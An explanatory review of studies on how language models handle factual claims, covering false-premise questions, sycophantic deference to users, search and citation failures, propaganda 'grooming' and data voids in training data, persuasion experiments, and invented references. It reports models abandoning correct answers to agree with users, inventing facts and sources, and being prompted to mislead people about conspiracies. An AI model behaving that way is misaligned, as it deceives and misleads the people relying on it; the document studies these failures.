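The question "Why did Canada ban protests against LGBTQ events?" assumes that Canada banned them. In ordinary writing, reasons usually follow a "why" question, so a model that predicts text has some tendency to give them. Kalai and colleagues mention a milder case, in which asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier assumes that one is heavier. They say models get such questions wrong because the questions differ from the training text.

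When a question contains a false premise, correcting it is better than saying "I don't know", because the model may have the information to do so. NPR used leading questions to test whether chatbots reject false premises, but its average also includes neutral questions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the wording.

Wang, Khalid and colleagues ask a model for reasons on the assumption that a claim is true, then on the assumption that it is false, and measure how far the two sets contradict each other. Given the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that has learned the capital should name Canberra both times. Their system searches for evidence when the reasons conflict. With GPT-4o, it achieved an F1 score of 0.76 on false claims in one dataset, compared with 0.66 for an earlier system. The two systems also searched differently, so the improvement can't be attributed to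 the contradiction measure alone. A fact-checker can put both assumptions to a model by hand and see whether the facts it gives change with the assumption.

A model can treat a user's stated belief as a premise. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* notes that raters prefer responses that agree with them. This training therefore rewards agreement, much as training for accuracy rewards guessing. In the climate test that IBTimes UK reported, the errors came from deference rather than ignorance, because the models had the right answer before users talked them out of it.

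A model's deference to the user is hardest to spot when a claim is half true. The model can change its verdict from "mostly true" to "mostly false" by stressing different facts, without stating anything false, so it is better to ask about such a claim without revealing which verdict you expect.

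## Why does access to evidence not always correct a model's verdict?

To check a claim against evidence, a model has to run a search, find reliable pages among the results, base its verdict on them and cite the right ones. Each step can fail separately. On new or obscure claims, the main problem seems to be a lack of good evidence. On familiar claims, a model may keep its memorized verdict even when the evidence for it is no longer there. Its citations also often don't support everything it states.

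### When a search makes the verdict worse

Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, had GPT-4o judge the same claims without search results and with up to five Google results for each claim. The claims came from 47 news stories that GPT-4o itself had written from prompts containing errors, such as one that put the 2024 Australian Open women's final on 20 January, a week early. The researchers split the stories by hand into 697 claims, looked up the answers themselves and found that 532 were false.

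| GPT-4o on 697 claims | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 349 (50%) | 493 (71%) |
| Wrong verdict | 33 (5%) | 92 (13%) |
| No verdict | 315 (45%) | 112 (16%) |

With search, GPT-4o declined to give a verdict far less often, which added 144 right verdicts and 59 wrong ones. Of the verdicts it gave, 16% were wrong, compared with 9% from memory. Whether search is an improvement depends on how heavily errors count. If a right verdict earns one point and a wrong one loses one, GPT-4o scores 316 from memory and 401 with search. If a wrong verdict loses three points, it scores 250 from memory and 217 with search.

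The gain came entirely from the false claims, and search made GPT-4o more likely to deny true ones. Of the 165 true claims, it judged 112 correctly, down from 143 without search, and 24 wrongly, up from 4.

The search returned nothing for 114 claims, but GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of them. Yao and colleagues suspect that an empty list under a line introducing the search results led it to guess that the claim was false. The guess was usually right because three quarters of the claims were false. Treating a lack of results as a sign of falsehood would be unreliable elsewhere, since many true local events are barely mentioned online.

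The researchers traced 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant search results, 10 to a lack of any results and 27 to faulty reasoning. In about seven in ten errors, therefore, the search gave the model no useful evidence.

GPT-4o is an old model, and it had only short extracts from a single search, whereas current chatbots can search again and open the pages they find. In Rothermel and colleagues' tests on claims from 2026, search raised the accuracy of all the newer models and reduced their bias against true claims.

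### When reliable pages are scarce

A search can only find what somebody has published. When reliable sources barely cover a topic, poor ones dominate the results. Researchers call such a topic a "data void".

*LLMs grooming or data voids* examines whether chatbots sometimes repeat Kremlin propaganda because of such gaps or because of "grooming", in which propagandists flood the web with falsehoods so that models will absorb them. In April 2025 the researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, running each prompt four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a site in Russia's Pravda network. A month earlier, NewsGuard had reported that chatbots repeated falsehoods 33% of the time, but the researchers object that its prompts were obscure and that it counted some answers as repeating a falsehood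 even though the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation.

The citations of Pravda sites came almost entirely from prompts about narrow claims, with details that only Pravda stories contained. The researchers conclude that data voids, where few other sources exist, are a likelier cause than deliberate manipulation. Their results show that the risk is concentrated in obscure claims, but they don't rule out manipulation, because a network that publishes millions of articles will become the main source on many topics that nobody else covers, whether or not it planned to.

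Such a gap is easy to fill. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* recounts The Guardian's reporting on an Israeli-funded website that posed as an American think tank and published more than half a million words in nine days. Planted text can also reach a model's stored knowledge. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found Pravda content in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages used to train AI models. Neither case shows how much the planted text changed any chatbot's answers.

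Some evidence suggests that the balance of sources affects accuracy. NPR reports that a working paper by Morgan Wack found more inaccurate answers where questionable sources are common and reliable ones are scarce. In NPR's own experiment, state-aligned sources appeared in Claude's answers more often when it failed to debunk a false narrative than when it succeeded.

Published fact-checks seem to help models reject false claims. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* tested four frontier models on 63 fabrications from eight influence operations and collected 2,268 answers. The models rejected the fabrication in 81% of answers, repeated it in 3% and left the matter unclear in 16%. They rejected 93% of fabrications that at least one certified fact-checking organisation had debunked, but only 76% of the others.

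The models also tended to echo the wording of corrections published early enough to be in their training data, which suggests that they learned the fact-checks during training. Still, the 17-point gap may overstate the effect of the fact-checks, because fact-checkers tend to pick prominent stories, which also attract other reliable reporting.

Full Fact's reporters asked models the same neutral questions just before publishing a fact-check and again afterwards. Of the 39 major errors Full Fact listed, 33 came before publication and six after. Every model that had accepted a fake photo of a Ryanair window corrected itself, but two Gemini models continued to call an AI-generated image of Earth real. Grok withdrew a quotation it had wrongly attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then said he was not the mayor.

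Other outlets may have published corrections in the meantime, so Full Fact's articles may not explain all of the improvement. Google objected that the charity had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that Gemini's website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. Google ran that retest after Full Fact had contacted it, so the results don't show what Gemini's users would have read in the first hours of a rumour. OpenAI also objected to the use of a developer channel, and added that the prompts linked to posts instead of including the images.

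Governments can shape what text is available across a whole language. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that models answer more favourably about governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. The comparison covered 37 countries, according to UC San Diego.

That result is a correlation, so the researchers studied China in more detail. They found that training datasets contained news the Chinese state had scripted or curated. When they trained an open model further on such text, it gave more positive answers about China's political institutions and leaders. Commercial models also answered more positively in Chinese than in English. In Good Authority, the researchers accept that no single part of the study proves their explanation, but they find the parts compelling together.

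The study doesn't give an error rate, because a favourable answer isn't necessarily false. A search in the same language would probably return much of the same state media, so retrieval would do little to remove the slant. Someone checking a claim about a government can at least ask in two languages and compare the answers.

### Taking the evidence away

A right verdict with evidence in the input doesn't prove that the model used the evidence, because it may have known the answer already. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, test this by removing whatever the model cites. They call the method Fact-Ablated Evaluation, and it works as follows:

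1. The model reads a claim and a set of numbered sentences. It labels the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and lists the sentences that justify the label.
2. The researchers delete those sentences and ask about the same claim again.
3. They repeat the deletion until they have done it four times, each time removing the sentences the model has just cited.

Suppose a model checks the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London and cites the one sentence that establishes it. If that sentence is then removed, the model should answer "not enough information". Some models instead keep the original label and cite an unrelated sentence or a sentence number that doesn't exist.

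Every claim in the test starts out with enough evidence to support or refute it, and the scoring keeps that original label as the correct one throughout. A model that relies only on the text should therefore drop to an accuracy of zero. If *a*₀ is accuracy with the full text and *a*ᵣ is accuracy after *r* deletions, the three measures are:

| Measure | Formula | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
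| Immediate sensitivity | 1 − *a*₁/*a*₀ | The first deletion removed most of the accuracy |
| End-state retention | 1 − *a*₄/*a*₀ | Little accuracy remained at the end, despite the name |
| Ideal offset | 1 − (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ + *a*₄)/4 | Accuracy stayed low across all four rounds |

The next table covers FEVER, a set of claims that people wrote and checked against Wikipedia. The accuracies after deletion are calculated from the published scores.

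| | Accuracy, full text | After one deletion | After four | Immediate sensitivity | Ideal offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 39% | 19% | 55% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 47% | 27% | 44% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83% | 27% | 4% | 67% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 20% | 1% | 75% | 91% |
| Llama, ordinary extra training | 96% | 86% | 86% | 11% | 14% |
| Llama, trained on deletions | 96% | 1% | 0% | 99% | 100% |

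Deng and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models rely more on stored knowledge than on the evidence they are given, but their figures don't fully support this. GPT-4o-mini lost more than half of its accuracy at the first deletion, and on the three datasets of scientific, climate and COVID-19 claims, its accuracy fell to about 1% or 2% by the last. It kept its verdicts mainly on the fourth dataset, FEVER, whose facts come from Wikipedia and probably appeared many times in its training data.

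Some of the remaining accuracy may be legitimate. GPT-4o-mini had cited only 70% of the sentences that human annotators marked as evidence in FEVER, so the first deletion left valid evidence in place for many claims. The annotators also missed some valid evidence. This explanation is weaker after four deletions, when Llama still gave the original verdict on more than a quarter of the claims.

The researchers also looked for signs of stored knowledge in Llama's internal activity. They compared its state just before it answered with its state when it judged the claim without any text. On three of the four datasets, deleting evidence made the two states more alike. This fits the idea that the model falls back on memory, though the shift was small on scientific claims, where the measure of alignment rose from 0.427 to 0.456.

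The copy of Llama with ordinary extra training was trained on claims paired with their evidence and scored 96%, yet removing the evidence it cited hardly changed its verdicts. This is the clearest example of why accuracy alone is not enough to judge a fact-checking system. Stored knowledge may be only part of the reason. "Not enough information" was never the right answer in the model's training examples, so it may have learned not to give that answer.

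Deng and colleagues' remedy, REAL, trains the model on each claim twice. The model is trained to give the right verdict and its evidence when it sees the full text, and to answer "not enough information" when the evidence has been deleted. To make sure the deletion removes all valid evidence, three other models first search the text for sentences that the annotators missed, and the researchers add those that at least two of the models agree on.

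On FEVER this almost eliminated verdicts without evidence and kept accuracy at 96%. On climate claims, the REAL copy was less accurate than the copy given ordinary extra training (75% compared with 84%). But it more often both gave the right label and cited at least one sentence that annotators had marked as evidence (69% of claims, compared with 62%).

All four off-the-shelf models are small or old, and the researchers didn't test a current frontier model. Larger models have more stored knowledge to rely on but may also follow instructions about evidence better, so it's hard to guess whether they would do better or worse.

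### Citations that don't support the answer

A reader can check a chatbot's answer against the pages it cites. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) did this on a large scale for the AI summaries at the top of Google's results. The researchers, at Washington University in St. Louis, ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 summaries. A language model split the summaries into about 98,000 claims and compared each with the text of the cited pages. Human reviewers agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts they checked.

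About one claim in nine (11.0%) lacked proper support.

| What the cited pages contain | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct or looser support | 89.0% | Ryan Coogler won a first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| No mention of the claim | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS |
| A contradiction | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon, when the source describes a flyby |
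| Conflicting statements | 1.4% | A film came out in 2024, when one source gives 2023 |

NPR described a small fraction of the unsupported claims as fabricated and the rest as lacking citations. The study used different categories. Every summary had citations, and the 7.0% are claims that none of the cited pages mentioned. Some of these may be true and come from a page Google didn't cite, and others may be invented, but the study doesn't separate the two. The 2.7% are more clearly faithfulness errors because a cited page contradicts them, though the model may have misread the page rather than invented the claim.

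The true rate of unsupported claims is probably below 11%. The researchers didn't collect text from social media and video sites, which some summaries cited. If those pages supported every claim they could have supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. The count also wrongly includes some weather forecasts, because the cited pages had changed before the researchers saved them.

One claim in nine was unsupported, but a reader who wants to trust a whole summary needs every claim to be supported. The average summary contained 13 claims, and only 42% of summaries had support for all of them. Oumi, an AI company, got a similar result on short factual questions. Of the summaries it could assess, 91% contained the correct answer, but only 39% were correct and had support for every claim, which is 43% of the correct ones.

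According to The Decoder, Google's answers became more accurate when it moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that their cited sources did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews* reports that Google objects that the benchmark behind Oumi's questions contains errors. Wrong reference answers would distort the 91% figure, but they would have much less effect on judgments of whether a cited page supports a sentence.

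Better sources don't seem to solve the problem either. Xu and colleagues found that the sites in Google's summaries were more credible on average than those in the ordinary results below, but a source's credibility had almost no relation to how well it supported the claims (the correlation was about 0.045, where 1 is a perfect relation). Google had already favoured fairly credible sites, so we can't infer much from the study about what would happen with really bad ones.

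Citation failures used to be cruder. In March 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center tested eight AI search tools and found that seven were more likely to answer incorrectly than to decline to answer (Columbia Journalism Review). The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok answered more questions correctly than the free ones but also had higher error rates, because they declined less often. Fortune (2025) also reported that the tools invented links and cited copied versions of articles.

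*How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) found similar problems in the same month. Across 1,920 outputs on 12 statements, models struggled to ground their text in real sources, and some strayed from the sources in the prompt. By contrast, the April 2025 study of Kremlin propaganda found no invented links in its 416 answers. The tasks differed, so the contrast doesn't prove that models improved. A working link is a weak safeguard, since the summaries in the 2026 study linked to real pages that didn't contain the claim.

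### Is the evidence missing, or does the model fail to use it?

The models DeVerna and colleagues tested scored high with curated summaries, but this only weakly supports the first explanation because the summaries contained the verdicts. Yao and colleagues counted more than twice as many search failures as reasoning failures, which is stronger support. The lower rejection rate for fabrications without a fact-check and Claude Opus 4.6's large gain from search in Rothermel and colleagues' test are also stronger support.

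But even with the full evidence in their input, the four off-the-shelf models in Deng and colleagues' test got 13% to 19% of the FEVER claims wrong. Better search can't fix those errors. They may not all come from stored knowledge, because a model can also misread a sentence or decline to judge when the evidence is sufficient. The contradicted claims in Google's summaries are a similar case, if the model had read the pages it cited.

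The two explanations probably apply to different claims. For a rumour that began this week, a model has little stored knowledge that could conflict with the evidence, so its verdict depends on whether the search finds any. When a fact is outdated, the search may find the new figure easily, but the model may still use the old one from its training. Fact-Ablated Evaluation removes evidence but never supplies evidence that contradicts what the model learned in training, so it doesn't measure which of the two the model follows.

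The remedies also conflict. A model that follows its input closely will do better with a good fact-check and worse with a planted article, while one that relies on stored knowledge may resist the planted article but miss the correction. Testing this requires both kinds of text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) describes a suitable method, which takes fact-checkers' articles, removes any sentence that gives away the verdict, and makes corrupted versions of the rest. A good fact-checking model should reach the right verdict from the uncorrupted version and not be misled by the corrupted one. A model could score perfectly on Fact-Ablated Evaluation and still accept both versions as true.

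## What happens to accuracy when a model argues for a side?

Models that argue for a side mostly state accurate facts, but changes that make them more persuasive tend to make them less accurate. In the largest experiment, 81% of the factual claims that models made in political arguments were accurate. For one model told to argue with facts and evidence, only 45% were. But a fact-checker found almost no errors in a sample of claims from a model arguing against conspiracy theories.

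### How the largest experiment worked

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with statements about a political issue on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed the issue with a model for up to ten turns, and then rated the statements again. The researchers told the model which position to defend, from a politically balanced set of 707, and randomly assigned it one of eight persuasion strategies. The basic strategy was to be as persuasive as possible. Others included telling stories, appealing to the participant's moral values, and presenting lots of high-quality facts and evidence.

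The persuasive effect is the average final rating of the people a model tried to persuade, minus the average in a control group that had no such conversation. If the control group averaged 55 and the other group 64, the effect would be 9 points.

GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and a version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of each one from 0 to 100. Hackenburg and colleagues counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. To validate the method, two professional fact-checkers scored 198 messages. The correlation between their average scores and the model's was 0.84.

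That correlation shows that the people and the model largely agreed on which messages were more accurate. It doesn't show that the overall error rate is right, because the correlation would be the same if the model scored every message ten points too low. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, one of the most accurate models in the study, so the validation is weaker for the other models. In Yao and colleagues' test, search made GPT-4o more likely to deny true claims, so some of the claims it marked as inaccurate here may be true.

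The rates also vary between experiments for no obvious reason. GPT-4.5 scored 70% in the second experiment and 81% in the third, although both used the same set of issues, so comparisons within one experiment are more trustworthy than any single rate.

### More facts, and more of them wrong

Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the copy picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from 5.9 to 9.0 points, but added only about 0.6 points on average to commercial models.

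The most persuasive prompt told models to use facts and evidence. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for the basic prompt. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added only 0.4 points.

These gains seem to come largely from the number of factual claims a model makes. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim per conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all conditions, and 75% among the commercial models.

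But more of the claims were wrong. The table compares four models' results under the information prompt in the third experiment with their averages under the other seven prompts.

| Third experiment | Claims per conversation | Claims rated accurate | Persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 3 → 11 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8 → 22 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
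| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9 → 28 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | 13 → 35 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

All four models became more persuasive and less accurate, even though the prompt asked for high-quality facts. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Training Llama models to pick the most persuasive reply also lowered their accuracy, though only by 2.2 points.

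Someone running a real campaign might combine every method that works. In the combinations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, models shifted opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. They also made about seven false claims per conversation instead of one, because they made more claims (22.5 instead of 5.6) and got a larger share of them wrong (30% instead of 16%).

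The pattern did not hold when the researchers trained Llama models to imitate the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. Accuracy rose by 4.9 points, and persuasiveness hardly changed.

### Do false claims persuade better than true ones?

The study doesn't show that false claims made the models more persuasive. Models that made more false claims also made more true ones, and either kind could explain the persuasion. Multiplying the averages in the table gives rough counts. Under the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o went from about 7 accurate and 2 inaccurate claims per conversation to about 17 accurate and 11 inaccurate. Grok-3 made the most false claims by far, yet was less persuasive than GPT-4.5.

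Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether inaccurate claims make a model more persuasive in two ways. First, they compared a Llama model told to use made-up information with the same model given the ordinary information prompt. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, and the persuasive effect fell by 0.7 points, which could be chance. This is a weak test because the model barely followed the instruction, and 73% of its claims were still accurate. Second, they compared all the conditions, adjusting for the total number of claims, and found that those with more inaccurate claims were not reliably more persuasive in any of the three experiments. This is better evidence, although the number of inaccurate claims rises with the total number of claims, which makes their effects hard to separate.

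In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), frontier models prompted to mislead people increased belief in conspiracy theories. But very large changes of mind were more common when the models argued against the theories than when they argued for them. Misled participants who then read a correction of the models' false claims typically ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start.

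If falsehood isn't what persuades, the most likely reason accuracy falls is that models run out of facts they know well. A model may know nine solid facts in favour of a transport policy, but if it has to produce 28, it will turn to claims it is less sure of. Kalai and colleagues argue that models tend to guess when they are unsure. The table is consistent with this explanation. The information prompt added about 18 claims to a conversation with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, and nearly half of these extra claims must have been wrong, compared with about a fifth of the claims it made under other prompts. A direct test would check whether the errors are concentrated in a model's more obscure claims.

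Changes to GPT-4o's training could explain why the March 2025 version was less accurate than its predecessor. The newer version made three times as many claims even without the information prompt, so its training may have encouraged longer and more confident answers. OpenAI doesn't disclose enough about that training to tell. Training changes wouldn't explain why accuracy fell within each model when only the prompt changed.

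Part of the fall in accuracy could also come from how it was measured. A model asked for evidence makes more specific claims, and a search is less likely to find a page that confirms an exact figure than one that confirms a general statement. If the checking model treated missing confirmation as a sign of error, it would overstate the fall. The fact-checkers' 198 messages don't rule this out for the less accurate models.

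### When accuracy depends on the side

A model's accuracy can also depend on which side it has to defend. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had models argue for candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and for or against a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. A Perplexity search model scored the messages' accuracy from 0 to 100.

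Vargiu and Nai (2025) write in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, that most of the statements were accurate. But in all three countries, models were less accurate when they argued for the right-leaning candidate.

| Experiment | Less accurate side | Gap in average accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Donald Trump, against Kamala Harris | 22.5 points |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki, against Rafał Trzaskowski | 6 points |
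| Canada | Pierre Poilievre, against Mark Carney | 2 to 3 points |
| Massachusetts | No clear difference between for and against | 1 point |

Lin and colleagues also found the American gap in 12 other models. They had these models write opening messages to 400 of the participants, and all were less accurate when arguing for Trump, by an average of about 49 points.

The scores don't directly measure how many claims were false, because Perplexity's model rated whole passages and took off points for opinion. One pro-Trump passage described how Trump raised his fist after an attacker wounded him, and presented this as proof of courage and leadership. The model found several sources that supported the description of events, but it gave the passage 80 and labelled the interpretation subjective. Hackenburg and colleagues rated individual claims, which separates fact from opinion better.

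Bias in the checking could also explain the gap, so the researchers tested for it. They had the search model rate 207 news articles that three professional fact-checkers had already rated. Its ratings correlated at 0.79 with the fact-checkers' average, while the fact-checkers' ratings correlated at 0.62 with one another. The researchers also showed 80 of the model's assessments to 801 Democrats and Republicans. On average, this group agreed with every assessment, though only barely for some. The participants were judging assessments they had just read, so they may have been inclined to accept them. Still, a gap of 22.5 points is too large to dismiss easily as the checker's bias.

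Vargiu and Nai suggest that persuasion by AI exploits imbalances in the information models have learned. A model's training data may contain a greater number of inaccurate arguments for one candidate than for the other, and the model may repeat them when told to make that candidate's case. The data may also contain fewer facts that help one side. The much smaller gaps in Canada and Poland suggest that the particular candidates, and what people have written about them, matter more than a general problem with right-wing positions. The study can't settle this because it included only one pair of candidates per country.

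The published estimates imply that the gap in the United States shrank from about 35 points in a model's first message to 9 in its fourth, mostly because the pro-Trump messages became more accurate. This doesn't fit well with the idea that models become less accurate as they use up good facts. However, the system in that experiment combined GPT-4o with a Perplexity search model, so it wasn't limited to facts from its training.

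The Canadian experiment is a clearer exception to the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy. When the researchers told models to avoid facts and evidence, the average accuracy score fell by 4.7 points, and the models arguing for Poilievre became less persuasive. They raised his share of the participants' votes by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 7.2 when they could use facts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they pushed models to supply as many facts as possible, which is different from allowing them to use evidence.

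### Arguing against conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports the most encouraging result. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk them out of it in three rounds of messages over about eight minutes. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later.

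A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 true, one misleading and none false. With a sample of that size, the actual rate of false claims could be a little over 2%, which would still be far below the rates in the political experiments.

*Science* has since published a warning about the paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the researchers had inconsistently applied their rules for screening participants, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data covering 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the effect was still about 20%. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found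 AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

Later experiments support the effect on belief. *Just the facts* varied the conversation in eight ways with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted under most of the changes. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that the conversations also reduced belief when participants thought they were talking to a person. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, extended the result to beliefs that often lie behind hateful messages. But a change in belief doesn't show that what the model said was true, and the 99% accuracy figure comes from a single sample of 128 claims.

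The instruction to persuade can't explain why the political models were so much less accurate, because Costello and colleagues also told their model to "very effectively persuade" the participant. Their model argued against conspiracy theories, most of which are false, so it usually had the better evidence on its side. Hackenburg and colleagues, however, assigned positions regardless of how well the facts supported them.

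The subjects differ too. People have written many detailed rebuttals of well-known conspiracy theories, so a model has probably seen the relevant facts many times. Arguments about British policy depend on less familiar figures that may have changed since training. An experiment on an unfolding event would separate these two explanations, because the model would be arguing for the correct side with few facts to draw on. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* studied changes in belief about such an event, the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024. Checking the model's claims in that study's conversations would show how much accuracy depends on the supply of facts.

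The models and the checking methods also differed. A person sorted GPT-4 Turbo's claims into a few categories, while GPT-4o scored the political claims on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-4o's August 2024 version, the closest in age to GPT-4 Turbo, was 90% accurate under most political prompts, which is much closer to GPT-4 Turbo's result than Grok-3's 45%. Replying to hateful claims could resemble either task, since some are old and thoroughly debunked, while others are new or partly true.

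### Invented references

A model asked to support its case may also invent sources. Most studies of this problem test models on academic writing, such as literature reviews, where the model doesn't have to take a side. They measure how often models invent references, but not whether arguing makes the problem worse.

Walters and Wilder (2023) set the usual baseline by asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short reviews on 42 topics and checking all 636 references by hand. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's did not exist. Of GPT-4's real references, 24% had substantive errors, such as a wrong volume or page number, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). Overall, about 62% of GPT-4's references were both real and correct, compared with about 26% of GPT-3.5's.

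GhostCite, a much larger study from 2026, shows that the problem persists. It covered 13 models, 40 research fields and 375,000 references. Between 14% and 95% of the references were hallucinated, depending on the model, so an average would be of little use for judging any particular chatbot. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* found that models still invent references when they can search the web, although a search should make it easy to confirm that a paper exists.

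The topic makes a large difference to how often models invent references, as it does to their arguments. In the test cited in *New sources of inaccuracy*, ChatGPT rarely invented references on topics of scientific consensus. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reports a check of 3,451 references from four models. When the prompt concerned lower-income countries, more than 80% of the references were hallucinated. Another study found that GPT-3.5's references in economics became less reliable as the questions became more specialised. Someone looking for evidence about a small minority group or a little-studied country should expect more invented sources than these models' overall rates suggest.

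Even specialists miss hallucinated references. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports that Ansari (2026) analysed 100 of them in 53 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Two thirds were completely invented, and all 100 had several details wrong. Another study found nearly 300 published papers with at least one hallucinated reference, most of them from 2025. These counts don't show how common such references are.

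Invented references are hard to spot because models often attach a made-up title to the names of real researchers or a real journal. A link doesn't show that a reference is real. In Walters and Wilder's sample, 18% of the invented references had one, compared with 5% of the genuine ones. Searching for the exact title is a better check, but only reading the paper will show whether it supports the claim.

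## What goes wrong when models write factual replies to hateful claims?

A reply to a hateful claim can fail because it cites an invented source, but it can also fail even if it contains nothing false. For *Debunking with Dialogue?*, Lisker, Gottschalk and Mihaljević (2025) had three models answer conspiracy posts from memory. About one reply in ten contained false or invented information, and many were too generic to rebut the post.

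### Five faults

Suppose somebody posts, "Police figures show that newcomers committed 40 of our town's 200 burglaries last year. They're all thieves." The figures are right, but newcomers make up 5,000 of the town's 25,000 people, so they commit burglary at the same rate as everyone else. A model's reply could go wrong in several ways.

| Fault | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Invented statistic | "Newcomers are 60% less likely than locals to commit burglary." | The model made up the figure, and the real rates are equal |
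| True fact that does not answer the claim | "Newcomers opened 30 shops here last year." | Shops have no bearing on burglary |
| Missing qualification | "Burglaries by newcomers have halved." | They halved between spring and summer, but the yearly total stayed the same |
| Vague condemnation | "Generalisations are harmful, and it's important to respect everyone." | The reply contains no facts about the town |
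| Denial of a true premise | "That's false. The police never published such a figure." | They did, and the poster can link to it |

A better reply would be, "The figure is right, but newcomers are a fifth of the town and committed a fifth of the burglaries, the same rate as everyone else. Nearly all of them had nothing to do with any burglary."

The invented statistic and the denial are factuality errors, and the remark about shops is a faithfulness error. The other two faults are harder to classify. A reply that leaves out a qualification can mislead readers even if every word is true, and a vague condemnation makes no factual claim. A test that counted only false sentences would give the condemnation a perfect score, and a model could improve its score by using fewer facts.

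Martone and colleagues give a real example of a missing qualification. A message about immigration claimed that "even Obama" thought it unfair to let people in without checks. GPT-4o mini replied that Obama had expressed concerns about immigration but had also said that securing the borders wasn't enough. It left out that he said this in 2005, as a senator, so a reader could easily take it for his view as president. The model's input included a fact-check that gave the date, so supplying evidence doesn't always prevent such omissions.

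Martone and colleagues also collected fact-checks of true claims that people can twist to support a stereotype, such as the claim that women in the UK earn less than men. If someone uses the pay gap to argue that women are worse workers, the reply has to accept that the gap exists but reject the conclusion.

### Replies to conspiracy theories

Lisker and colleagues imagined a charity employee who wants a draft reply to post on X. They collected 152 posts, half about a "deep state" or scheming "globalists" and half about engineered weather, vaccines and similar subjects. In late 2024 they asked GPT-4o and two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer each post. The prompt offered four strategies: refute the post with fact-checks, give another explanation, tell a story, or encourage critical thinking. The prompt included no documents, so the facts had to come from the models'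 stored knowledge. The researchers rated all 456 replies on 12 criteria.

In about 10% of the replies that used fact-checking, the model denied a true event, made up a fact or wrote something with no apparent regard for the truth. In one reply, the model wrote that people often use "globalist" as a euphemism for "those who want to help the world". Elsewhere the paper gives 10% as a share of all replies, which would mean more errors.

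Some errors would be hard to catch. A number might be real but come from a different report, or describe something else in the right report. Searching for such a number wouldn't expose the error, because the search would find it. One quotation was partly real and partly made up. Names were an even stronger sign of error. Apart from three historical figures, every person the models introduced was either fictional or attached to incorrect information.

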